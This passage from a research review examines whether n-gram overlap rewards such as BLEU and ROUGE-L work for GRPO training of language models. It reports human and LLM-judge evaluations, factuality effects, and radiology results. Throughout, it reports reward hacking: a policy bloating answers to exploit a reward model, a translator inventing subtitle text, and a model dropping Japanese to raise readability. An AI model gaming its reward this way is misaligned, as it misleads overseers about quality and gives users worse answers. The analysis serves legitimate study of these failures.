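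The pattern was milder in the other three cases, which were the smaller model in both directions and the larger model from English to Chinese. Training on BLEU raised COMETKiwi in all three. XCOMET rose in two but fell by 1.5 points when the smaller model translated into Chinese. Adding the two rewards together worked well in all four cases, and even gave higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU alone. Chang and colleagues saw no such benefit from combining BLEU with a reward model.

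In the cases where BLEU did harm, the model was already fairly capable. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could already translate well into English, with an XCOMET score about two points below GPT-4o's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already a finished chat model, and Chang and colleagues' easiest prompts were those the model already answered most like the reference. Perhaps BLEU helps mainly while a model still has basic things to learn, as it did for the older translation networks that were new to TED talks. This is a guess made after seeing a few results, and English-to-Chinese translation with the 3-billion-parameter model doesn't fit it neatly.

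Elmakies and colleagues also compared BLEU with other overlap rewards on spoken question answering. Each reward gave the best score on its own metric, but the losses on other metrics varied. Training on ROUGE-L instead of BLEU raised ROUGE-L by only 0.6 points and lowered BLEU by 7. MIXER's results on headline generation were similar ten years earlier. Without the KL penalty, Elmakies and colleagues' model diverged, especially on larger datasets, but Feng and colleagues got large gains without it.

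### How much does BLEU save?

Chang and colleagues report that BLEU is 48 times faster than a reward model. This figure counts only scoring time and uses the faster of two BLEU programs, which took 0.0008 seconds per answer, against 0.0393 for the reward model. The program they used in training took 0.0048 seconds per answer, so it was about eight times faster than the reward model.

Scoring is a small part of GRPO, which spends most of its time generating answers and updating the policy. Jiang and colleagues timed a full training step for Qwen2.5-3B on eight GPUs:

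| Reward | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Random | 121.6 |
| BLEU | 122.4 |
| RLVRR | 122.4 |
| Checklist marked by GPT-4o-mini | 128.9 |
| RLPR | 129.4 |
| Reward model | 131.6 |

Replacing the reward model with BLEU therefore shortened training by 7%. It also frees the GPU memory that the reward model would occupy. Not having to build a reward model would save more, but neither team built one, since both used a publicly available one.

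Chang and colleagues bought reference answers for a pool of 50,000 prompts from Claude-3.7-Sonnet for $237, from o4-mini for $92 and from DeepSeek-V3 for $23, while Gemini's were free at the time. Training on the 5,000 hardest prompts takes ten times as many references as training on 5,000 random ones, because all 50,000 need references before anyone can tell which are hardest. Jiang and colleagues' method needs keywords and style checks as well as references, and they estimate that preparing 10,000 prompts with GPT-4o-mini costs $21.

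## Did the trained models game the reward, and do people like their answers?

Researchers can show that a policy has hacked BLEU only if its BLEU score rose on new prompts while an independent measure of quality fell below its starting level. Most of the recent experiments used a language model to judge quality. By that measure, Chang and colleagues' main BLEU runs seem to have improved quality, since average benchmark scores rose for all three starting models. But an LLM judge that overrates some kinds of answers can miss a decline or give lower scores when readers wouldn't notice a difference, so two teams also asked people to judge the answers.

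### Two annotators and 120 pairs of answers

Chang and colleagues took 30 requests from each of their four benchmarks and compared the answers of two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on BLEU and the other on the reward model. Two annotators read each pair in random order, without knowing which model had written which answer, and could call a tie. Both were co-authors of the paper, though they had not helped set up the task or seen any of the models' answers before.

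One annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-model answer in 67.5% of the 120 pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that people find the two models about equally good, but these percentages count ties in BLEU's favour. The annotators strictly preferred the reward-model answer in 32.5% and 47.5% of pairs, respectively.

Both annotators had a clear preference in only 63 of the 120 pairs, so at least one of them called a tie in each of the other 57. The BLEU-trained model therefore won at most 87 of the 240 judgements, while the other model won 96. That difference could easily be chance, so "about equal" is a fair summary.

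The annotators often disagreed. On the 63 pairs where both had a preference, their Cohen's kappa was 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement was about 50%, they picked the same answer in roughly two thirds of these pairs.

This test is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the annotators never saw answers from the untrained model. Both trained models could have become worse, though the benchmark scores make that unlikely.

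### Where "Certainly!" comes from

Before the human test, Chang and colleagues removed opening phrases such as "Certainly!" because they might have biased the annotators. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% of its answers this way, and the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% this way.

"Certainly!" appears in fewer than 1% of the Tülu 3 references used in the main experiments, so opening an answer with it almost never increased the overlap that BLEU rewards. The Qwen models trained with the reward model often opened with "Sure!" instead, in 35.2% of answers from the larger model and 70.6% from the smaller one. Both phrases were rare in answers from the Qwen models before this training and from every version of Llama. Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplifies slight tendencies that Qwen picked up in pretraining.

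GRPO could make an opening like "Certainly!" more common because it reinforces every token in a high-scoring answer, including tokens that contributed nothing to the score. If the untrained model's few answers that began with "Certainly!" usually addressed the request, while many others went off topic, the phrase would spread along with the habit of addressing the request. BLEU would barely penalize the phrase, since adding two unmatched tokens to a 300-token answer lowers single-word precision by less than 1%. Nobody has tested this explanation.

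Chang and colleagues also measured the style of the answers across all four benchmarks. They calculated repetition as the share of repeated words and phrases, averaged over lengths of one to four words. The SFT models had been trained for one pass through the data.

| Starting model | Training | Tokens per answer | Repetition | Answers with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | BLEU | 686 | 15.5% | 71% |
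| | Reward model | 554 | 13.2% | 91% |
| | SFT | 947 | 20.1% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | BLEU | 922 | 19.5% | 71% |
| | Reward model | 701 | 15.9% | 85% |
| | SFT | 1,260 | 22.6% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BLEU | 578 | 18.9% | 62% |
| | Reward model | 764 | 16.0% | 91% |
| | SFT | 675 | 17.4% | 42% |

Training with BLEU produced more repetitive answers than training with the reward model in all three cases. On the Qwen models, this may be because the answers were longer, which gives phrases more chances to recur. Length can't explain it on Llama, where the BLEU-trained model's answers were shorter but still more repetitive.

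Clipping should discourage repetition, but only in text that BLEU scores. Training capped answers at 512 tokens, but the BLEU-trained models averaged more than that on the benchmarks, so many of their answers ran past the length the reward had covered. The table has no figures for the untrained models, so it doesn't show whether BLEU training increased or reduced repetition.

### ROUGE-L against three other rewards

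Li and colleagues tested for reward hacking more directly by having people rate the starting model as well. They used ROUGE-L rather than BLEU, and compared it with BERTScore, PrefBERT (their small network that reads the answer and the reference together) and a 3-billion-parameter preference reward model.

Li and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Both had already completed their developer's chat training, so further training could damage more existing ability than in the raw models Chang and colleagues used. Li and colleagues trained them with GRPO, using four answers per prompt and one pass through about 29,500 prompts. The references were Reddit users' answers from ELI5, an older OpenAI model's answers from the Alpaca collection, and human-written documents from the LongForm collection, for which a language model had written matching requests.

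GPT-4 then compared each test answer with its reference and rated it from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, conciseness and completeness. Four of the authors used the same criteria to rate answers from the 3B models, without seeing the models' names. The table shows the reported averages, with answer length in words.

| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, people | 3B, words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
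| None beyond the starting model | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| SFT | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated both models' answers lower after training on ROUGE-L than before. The decline was severe for the smaller model, whose share of answers rated 4 or 5 fell from 39% to 9%. On the 3B model, the ROUGE-L reward rose by 0.05 during training while GPT-4's average rating fell by 0.22, as would be expected from reward hacking.

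The reward rose by only 0.05, but this may reflect a real change in the text, because good and bad answers often have similar ROUGE-L scores. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on ELI5, the scores of the leading system and of random answers to other questions differed by only 0.08. Li and colleagues interpret the small rise differently, as a sign that ROUGE-L gave the model too little to learn from.

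The lower ratings may also be due to the references. SFT on the same references lowered the 1.5B model's rating to 2.57, almost the same as after ROUGE-L training. Li and colleagues describe many of the Reddit answers as casual, low in quality or wrong. A chat model may already write better answers, so rewarding it for resembling these could make its answers worse. That would still count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if ROUGE-L had tended to favour the better answers before training. If the references are the cause, better ones might solve the problem without any change to the ROUGE-L formula.

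PrefBERT used the same references without causing a similar fall. It was trained on quality ratings, so it could give a high score to an answer that was better organised than the reference. As one sign of this, 81% of answers from the 3B model trained with PrefBERT contained Markdown, compared with 29% for the starting model and 22% after ROUGE-L training.

GPT-4's ratings of the 3B model fell after ROUGE-L training, but the human raters' average rose slightly, from 3.21 to 3.31. When the human raters ranked the answers of seven models, the ROUGE-L model also had a higher win rate than the starting model, 17.1% to 12.6%. They didn't rate the 1.5B models, whose GPT-4 ratings had fallen much more.

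In their written comments, Li and colleagues were less favourable about the ROUGE-L answers, calling them generic and sometimes repetitive. The share of repeated word pairs had risen from 4.7% to 8.6%. In one of their examples, the ROUGE-L model was asked to categorise three AI technologies but just defined each one. A policy optimising for the most probable overlap would write standard definitions like these. But Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model with the highest human ratings in the study, also answered with three separate definitions.

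### Errors in the human ratings

The averages from the human test contain at least one error. PrefBERT's overall average is given as 3.36, which can't be right because its averages on the three datasets are all higher (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5).

Li and colleagues say they sampled 50 prompts from each dataset. If so, the overall average should be the plain mean of the three dataset averages, which would be 3.55 for PrefBERT, 3.20 for ROUGE-L and 3.27 for the starting model. ROUGE-L training would then have lowered the human rating by 0.07 instead of raising it by 0.10.

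The number of ratings is also uncertain. The reported shares of answers rated 4 or 5 include 13.41% and 41.46%, which match 11 and 34 out of 82 but no whole number out of 150. The paper's public listing shows only the version Li and colleagues submitted on 18 June 2025, with no correction. The safest reading is that the raters noticed little change, for better or worse, in the 3B model after ROUGE-L training.

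The raters also judged more than accuracy. When asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a reference answer describing him as a film actor and director, while the PrefBERT-trained model described him as a technology entrepreneur who founded a furniture company. Li and colleagues praise the second answer for its "depth, context, and narrative structure", although under their rating criteria an answer must not contradict the reference.

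### When longer answers earn more

GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed most about the 3B policy trained on the reward model. GPT-4 gave it 3.99, its highest score for any 3B policy. People gave it 2.55, well below the 3.21 they gave the starting model. On ELI5 questions, GPT-4's average was 4.29 and the human average was 2.30.

Length is the likely reason. The policy's answers grew from 194 words to 710, and after about 60 training steps it was already using all 1,024 tokens it was allowed. Its reward rose along with answer length and then levelled off. The human raters found these answers bloated with unnecessary information, whereas GPT-4 gave them high scores despite instructions to value conciseness. The error in PrefBERT's averages doesn't change this result, because people rated the long answers below the starting model's on all three datasets.

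The clearest case of reward hacking in either study happened with the preference reward model, not an overlap reward. The reward rose, but people liked the trained model's answers much less than those it wrote before training.

The result also raises doubts about experiments that rely only on an LLM judge, including most of Chang and colleagues' results. A judge that favoured long answers would have given an advantage to their BLEU-trained Qwen models, which wrote more than the ones trained on the reward model. Their reward model didn't produce the same runaway growth in answer length. It was a different and larger network, and their 512-token training limit left less room for growth.

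### How learned rewards fail under pressure

Researchers had studied this kind of failure in learned rewards before GRPO existed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold standard" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised policies against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept improving, while the gold score peaked and then declined.

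For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed a simple curve, given in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024):

gain in quality = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far from the start, or about 7.4 times as far in KL divergence. A policy on this curve would therefore decline over most of the distance from the start to this second point, while still doing better than the starting model. BLEU may not follow the same curve.

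In the 2022 experiments, larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores grew by a similar amount. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting point without measurably improving the gold score. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early.

The 2024 paper describes the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not prevent the decline. Small policies like those in Li and colleagues' study may therefore be especially prone to this failure.

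Policies can exploit features other than length. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations of Chinese video subtitles from those of Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. They then used GRPO to train the Qwen model against it. The reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's ratings of the translations improved at first and then got worse. The policy had started to add translations of text that wasn't in the source, without any obvious change in length. The only mistakes in the reward model's training data were the Qwen model's original ones, so the reward model became unreliable once the policy's translations changed.

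To fix this, they alternated between training the policy and retraining the reward model on the policy's latest translations. On subtitles, this raised GPT-4o's average rating of the translations from 3.13 before training to 3.68 after the second round, but a third round lowered it to 3.53. They then taught the reward model to predict BLEU as well, hoping to keep the training from going wrong, and tested this version on standard translation data.

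| Chinese to English, standard data | BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.60 | 68.61 |
| Three rounds, preference reward only | 26.73 | 73.28 |
| Three rounds, with predicted BLEU | 33.42 | 73.61 |

Adding predicted BLEU raised actual BLEU by almost seven points without lowering COMETKiwi, the learned metric that doesn't use a reference. Li, Yu and colleagues say it made training more stable. The evidence is indirect, because the unstable run was on subtitles and the runs with predicted BLEU were on other data. On the standard data, COMETKiwi rose in every round even without predicted BLEU.

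*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which leading reward models can score meaningless text above good answers.

### Anchored by the reference, or not trained for long enough?

Nothing in the BLEU and ROUGE-L experiments looks as bad as the 710-word answers or the invented subtitles. This may be because both metrics compare the answer with a reference. Meaningless text shares few long runs of words with a sensible reference, and BLEU can never exceed 1. A reward model scores answers without a reference, so its scores can keep rising as the policy produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

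Li and colleagues' study gives this idea some support. Training with the three rewards that use the reference produced answers averaging 180, 182 and 258 words, while training with the reward model, which doesn't use it, produced answers averaging 710. PrefBERT, one of the three, is a trained network like the reward model, so learned scoring alone doesn't explain the longer answers. But the comparison includes only one reward model, and the one in Chang and colleagues' study led to shorter answers than BLEU did on both Qwen models.

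An anchor also has to carry enough weight in the total reward. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They added two rewards together: BLEURT, which compares a translation with a reference, and a score for readability. GRPO normalises only the sum, so the reward that varies more from one answer to the next has more influence. When two rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation of each with the advantage is

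standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the sum

For example, if a reference-based score and a second reward have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.15, their correlations with the advantage are 0.32 and 0.95, so the policy learns mostly from the second reward.

Readability was the more variable reward in their experiments. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote simplified English sentences instead of Japanese translations. GPT-4o-mini rated the trained model's output above the starting model's only 35.6% of the time. When Ichihara and colleagues normalised each reward separately before adding them, the figure rose to 68.8%. For the other two starting models, the figure was at least 50% even with ordinary GRPO, although their BLEURT scores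 also dropped.

BLEU's failures may also have been milder because none of these experiments optimized for it very hard. Chang and colleagues' main runs lasted 1,250 updates, and they list training time as something they did not fully explore. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries more and more strictly by ROUGE, people's preference for them eventually fell.

Training time alone can't explain the contrast in Li and colleagues' study, because every policy made one pass through the same prompts and the policy trained on the reward model reached its length limit early. But the same number of updates can change two policies by different amounts, and a policy trained on a noisy reward such as ROUGE-L may need far more updates before it produces text that exposes the reward's flaws.

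Chang and colleagues' smaller runs give a rough idea of the effect of longer training. They trained on the 1,000 and the 5,000 hardest prompts, which would take 250 and 1,250 updates if each run made one pass through its prompts. With the reward model, the longer run on Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than the shorter one on all four benchmarks, by 1.8 points on average. With BLEU, the longer run scored lower on three of the four, and its average was 0.7 points lower.

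These differences are small, and the larger set contains easier prompts, on which BLEU works less well. The results are consistent with a reward that stops helping quite early in training, but they don't show that further training does harm.

A proper test would train copies of one model on the same prompts, some with BLEU and others with a reward model, for many times longer than the earlier runs. People would rate the answers at regular intervals, and researchers would record the KL divergence from the starting model to compare policies that had moved equally far from it. If the reference answers prevent the policy from gaming BLEU, its ratings should level off as its BLEU score approaches a ceiling. If the earlier runs were too short to reveal gaming, the BLEU-trained policy's ratings should eventually fall as BLEU continues to rise. None of the BLEU and ROUGE-L training runs described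 here included such a test.

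## Why would matching a reference make an answer more or less true?

BLEU can't check claims, so it can affect the truth of an answer only through the reference, whose words include names, dates and numbers. Chang and colleagues report that their BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on an automatic factuality measure than both the SFT model and the one trained with a reward model on two of three question sets. The way BLEU works suggests some reasons for such a gain, but also several ways the reward could make answers less true.

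### Names and numbers as shared words

If the reference is correct, a correct answer shares its names and figures, and an incorrect one doesn't. In an example that Chang and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. One reply gave 6.1 billion, as the reference did, and scored 0.18. The other gave different figures and scored 0.10. The first reply's headings for the two languages also matched the reference, which added to the gap.

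A preference reward model isn't given a reference, so it can penalise a wrong population figure only if it learned the right one in training. It probably didn't learn obscure facts, so its score for an answer about one depends on other features, such as how detailed or confident the answer sounds. It should do better on errors common enough to be covered in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that training on human feedback reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

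A single factual error lowers BLEU less in a longer answer. If an answer copies the reference except for one wrong number near the middle, the error lowers BLEU by 14% in a 20-word answer, by 2.6% in a 100-word answer and by 0.8% in a 300-word answer. Eight sampled answers of 300 words differ in many other ways, so within one GRPO group, an answer with the wrong number can easily outscore one with the right number because its wording happens to match the reference better. Averaged over many groups, the right number gives at most a small advantage.

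That edge applies only to facts in the training prompts. A factuality test covers other facts, and a few thousand training answers can't supply them all. If training on BLEU makes a model more truthful on new questions, it has probably changed a general tendency, such as how readily the model states details it has barely learned.

### Facts the model already has

Research on SFT suggests how training could change such a habit. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when a model learns to give answers it didn't know before. The model, Google's pretrained PaLM 2-S, had to answer short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" from memory.

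To test what the model knew, the researchers asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact unknown if none of these 170 answers was right. A fact was highly known if the most probable answer was right every time, maybe known if it was right some of the time, and weakly known if only random samples were ever right. They then trained separate copies of the model, each on one category, and gave every copy the same test.

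| Category used for SFT | Accuracy when training stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes through the unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had reliably answered before. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes one possible cause from other research: learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

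The damage came late in training. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the peak of accuracy on a separate set of questions, usually after five to ten passes, the model had learned most of the known examples in a mixed training set but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. With further training, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples the model learned.

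SFT trains the model towards every fact in the reference, whereas GRPO can only reinforce what the policy writes. If the policy has a 10% chance of giving the right date, a group of eight answers will include that date 57% of the time. With a 1% chance, the group will include it 8% of the time, and for a fact that is unknown in Gekhman and colleagues' sense, the probability is close to zero. Training on BLEU may therefore strengthen facts that the policy already gets right some of the time, without teaching it new ones.

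This is a hypothesis, because Gekhman and colleagues studied SFT with very short answers, not GRPO or BLEU, and Chang and colleagues didn't sort the facts in their references by whether Qwen knew them. It also fits Chang and colleagues' comparison poorly. Their main SFT model made one pass through the data, whereas Gekhman and colleagues saw the harm from unknown facts after many passes. And GRPO trains a policy only on its own answers whether the reward comes from BLEU or a reward model, so this mechanism can't explain why BLEU would do better.

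### A false date costs the same as a synonym

Take an invented reference of 20 different words: "The old lighthouse near Port Ellery first shone in 1903 and guided fishing boats home for almost sixty years afterwards." The year is the tenth word. An answer that copies the sentence but writes 1930 gets these precisions:

p₁ = 19/20, p₂ = 17/19, p₃ = 15/18, p₄ = 13/17

Their geometric mean is 0.86, and the brevity penalty is 1 because the lengths match. Replacing "almost" with "nearly" also gives 0.86. Every word from the fourth to the seventeenth belongs to the same number of runs, so changing any one of them lowers BLEU by the same amount, whether or not the sentence stays true.

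A true answer in different words scores much lower. "From 1903 fishing boats steered home for almost sixty years by the light of an old lighthouse near Port Ellery" also has 20 words and gives the right year, but it scores only 0.40. Adopting the reference's phrasing but getting the date wrong would more than double that score. Correcting the date would then add just 0.14. A policy that responds to these differences can therefore raise its score much more by imitating the reference's style than by getting its facts right.

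*EditGRPO* (2025), a paper on writing radiology reports, criticizes BLEU and ROUGE for treating a difference in wording like a medically significant error.

### Why BLEU favours a guess

A language model will always be unsure of some facts. Kalai and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% wrong.

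Imagine that the policy can't tell when the lighthouse first shone. The reference will say 1903 with a probability of 0.4, and two other years have a probability of 0.3 each. The policy can name a year, leave it out or admit that it doesn't know. If the rest of the sentence matches the reference, the scores are:

| Treatment of the year | BLEU |
|---|---|
| The reference's year | 1.00 |
| Any other year | 0.86 |
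| "in 1903" left out | 0.81 |
| "in an unknown year" | 0.77 |

Naming 1903 scores 0.91 on average. Even a wrong year scores higher than no year, because leaving the year out also breaks up runs of words and shortens the answer. Admitting doubt scores nothing for the year and adds two unmatched words. BLEU would therefore favour a guess here even if the policy had only a 1% chance of being right.

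Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive in the tests that developers use to compare language models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are scored this way. The exception is WildBench, which Chang and colleagues also used, but its grading scale may still put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false claims.

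They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.5, a mistake loses one point, so naming 1903 with a 0.4 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the model should say that it doesn't know. BLEU can't apply this penalty because it can't distinguish a false year from a harmless synonym.

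BLEU differs from the graders that Kalai and colleagues analyse, which check whether an answer is correct and give no credit for expressing doubt. BLEU gives partial credit for every matching run of words, so it rewards doubt if the reference expresses it. If the reference says "nobody knows when the lighthouse first shone", an answer that confidently gives a year would lose matches. References from a careful author could therefore teach a policy to express doubt.

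References that express doubt would teach the policy to express doubt where the author was unsure, which may not be where the policy is unsure. A strong model can correctly state thousands of facts that a model with 3 billion parameters never learned. Rewarding the small model for resembling those answers encourages it to sound equally sure without the same knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites a related result, that fine-tuned models respond to questions they can't answer by imitating the answers given to unknown questions in their training data. If those answers were all confident and specific, the model's answers will be too.

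### When the reference is wrong

When the reference contains a mistake, an answer that repeats it scores higher than a true one. If the lighthouse first shone in 1903 but the reference gives 1930, the true answer scores 0.86 and the false one scores 1. Adding correct references doesn't remove the credit for the wrong year, because a year that appears in one of five references gets the same credit as a year that appears in all five.

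A true reference can also contain claims that the writer of the answer couldn't have known. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) examined this problem in systems that turn a table of facts into prose. The WikiBio dataset pairs tables about people with short biographies, many of which mention things that aren't in the table. A system can match those parts only by inventing them, and it may lose points for including correct facts from the table that the biography leaves out. The paper proposes a metric called PARENT, which also counts words as correct if the table supports them.

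*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that ROUGE and BERTScore correlated only very weakly with human judgements of whether summaries were faithful or factual. Textual entailment, in which a trained network judges whether one text follows from another, had a moderate correlation with faithfulness (between 0.40 and 0.59) and a weak one with factuality. *FEQA* (2020) found that ROUGE correlated weakly with faithfulness on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and had no significant correlation with it on XSum, a dataset whose summaries reword the article more freely.

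Part of the problem is which text the summary is compared with. In *FFCI* (2020), single-word ROUGE had a correlation of 0.20 with human judgements of faithfulness when summaries were compared with the reference, and 0.36 when they were compared with the source article. Both versions count matching words, but only the article contains the evidence for the summary's claims.

These older summarisers weren't trained on the metrics, so the correlations don't show how training on an overlap reward affects a model's accuracy.

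### Evidence from chest X-rays

Research on radiology reports comes closer to a direct test. A model generates a report from a chest X-ray, and the reference is a radiologist's report on the same X-ray. Programs can extract the medical findings from both texts, so researchers can reward either shared words or shared findings. Two measures of shared findings are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. CheXpert F1 compares which of 14 categories, such as pneumonia or a fracture, each report marks as present. RadGraph F1 compares the body parts and findings each report mentions and how they are related.

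Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters that accepts images. They used a modified form of GRPO with four reports per X-ray and tried BLEU and both clinical scores as rewards. Training on CheXpert F1 collapsed early every time they tried it, which they blame on how widely the score varied within a group. The other two rewards gave these results:

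| Reward | BLEU | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.118 | 0.474 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.123 | 0.480 |
| BLEU | 0.143 | 0.506 |

Training on BLEU improved the diagnoses more than training on RadGraph F1 did. It also raised RadGraph F1, from 0.220 to 0.246. Guo and colleagues argue that RadGraph F1 is easy to game by stuffing a report with keywords. In their example, a jumble that begins "lungs lungs clear clear" scores 0.750 on RadGraph F1, while a sensible report scores 0.500. BLEU ranks the two correctly, with 0.029 for the jumble and 0.167 for the sensible report.

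In the same example, the reference includes the phrase "no pleural effusion or pneumonia". A copy of the reference without the word "no" would reverse the diagnosis, yet its BLEU score would be nearly 0.9, more than five times that of the sensible report.

Mistakes like that don't seem to have dominated the reports the policy wrote. Guo and colleagues sampled four reports for each of 2,130 X-rays and checked whether BLEU and CheXpert F1 placed each report on the same side of its group's average. Before reinforcement learning, the two scores agreed 75.6% of the time, and the same report scored highest on both 61.9% of the time. After training, these figures rose to 80.5% and 78.2%. The rise may partly reflect less varied output, because the two scores automatically agree when all four reports are identical.

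BLEU was one of several influences on the model in this experiment. The prompt listed conditions that a separate classifier had detected in the X-ray. Every three passes, the method reset the policy to the version with the best validation score so far, and RadGraph F1 had a small weight in that score. A KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. When Guo and colleagues removed the penalty, training collapsed early. The model they report from that run had a higher BLEU than before reinforcement learning, at 0.132, but its CheXpert F1 was slightly lower, at 0.463.

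In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) got similar results with a different model (8 billion parameters). One of their rewards was GLEU, the overlap score that Google's translation team designed for single sentences. Training on it improved every metric they measured, including the clinical ones. Training on RadGraph F1 improved only RadGraph F1 and led to very short reports, which they interpret as reward hacking. RadCliQ, which combines BERTScore with two clinical scores, was the best reward on four of the seven metrics.

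Other results show that text overlap can fall while clinical accuracy rises. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with SFT scored 22.0 on BLEU-2, which counts only single words and word pairs, and 16.9 on RadGraph F1, which measures clinical accuracy. The next stage of training made the reports shorter, so BLEU-2 fell to 14.9, but RadGraph F1 rose to 20.4. A final stage of GRPO raised BLEU-2 to 23.4 and RadGraph F1 to 27.9.

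*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) combined several metrics in one reward. Clinical errors fell steadily throughout training when the reward included a term for them, but stopped falling when it didn't. However, the same GPT-4-based tool supplied the error term and counted the errors, so the model trained with that term had the advantage of being trained on the measure used to evaluate it.

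A clinical reward can also be stable. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, first rewarded only an F1 score for diagnoses, then added a small weight for BLEU-2 to make the reports more fluent. Their model reached an F1 of 0.516, close to the 0.506 that Guo and colleagues got by rewarding BLEU. But the two teams used different programs to identify the diagnoses, so we can't tell from these scores which reward is better.

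All of these metrics compare the model's report with the radiologist's, so they would also reward the model for repeating a radiologist's mistake.

Radiology also suits BLEU unusually well. Lu and colleagues observe that most of the words in a report come from stock phrases. Two accurate reports on the same X-ray are therefore likely to share long runs of words, and a true paraphrase loses less of its score than it would in ordinary prose. The reference describes the same image the model is given, so training can improve how the model interprets new images. By contrast, a model asked when an obscure lighthouse was first lit has no image to examine and must rely on what it learned in training.

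## What do the factuality measurements show?

Chang and colleagues also tested accuracy on questions that a model has to answer from memory. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on BLEU, one on the reward model and one with SFT. The test used 200 questions from FreshQA, many about facts that change over time; 100 history questions from the Reddit forum AskHistorians; and 100 prompts from LongFact, which ask for detailed information about objects and concepts. They report no factuality results for the smaller Qwen model or for Llama.

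### How VeriScore counts facts

Chang and colleagues scored the answers with VeriScore, an automatic measure that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed for long answers that mix checkable facts with other material. Kim and Iyyer also co-wrote the BLEU paper with Chang.

One language model reads an answer sentence by sentence, using the neighbouring sentences as context, and lists the checkable claims, skipping opinions, advice and fiction. A program enters each claim into Google Search and collects the titles and excerpts of up to ten results. A second language model decides whether these results support every part of the claim.

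If an answer contains C claims and the search results support S of them, then

precision P = S / C

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims per answer across all the models they tested. It is 4 for FreshQA, 21 for AskHistorians and 32 for LongFact. An answer with no supported claims scores zero, and a model's score is the average over its answers.

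In this formula, additional supported claims can offset unsupported ones. On FreshQA, an answer with three claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, so it scores 0.86. An answer with eight claims, two of them unsupported, has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, so it also scores 0.86.

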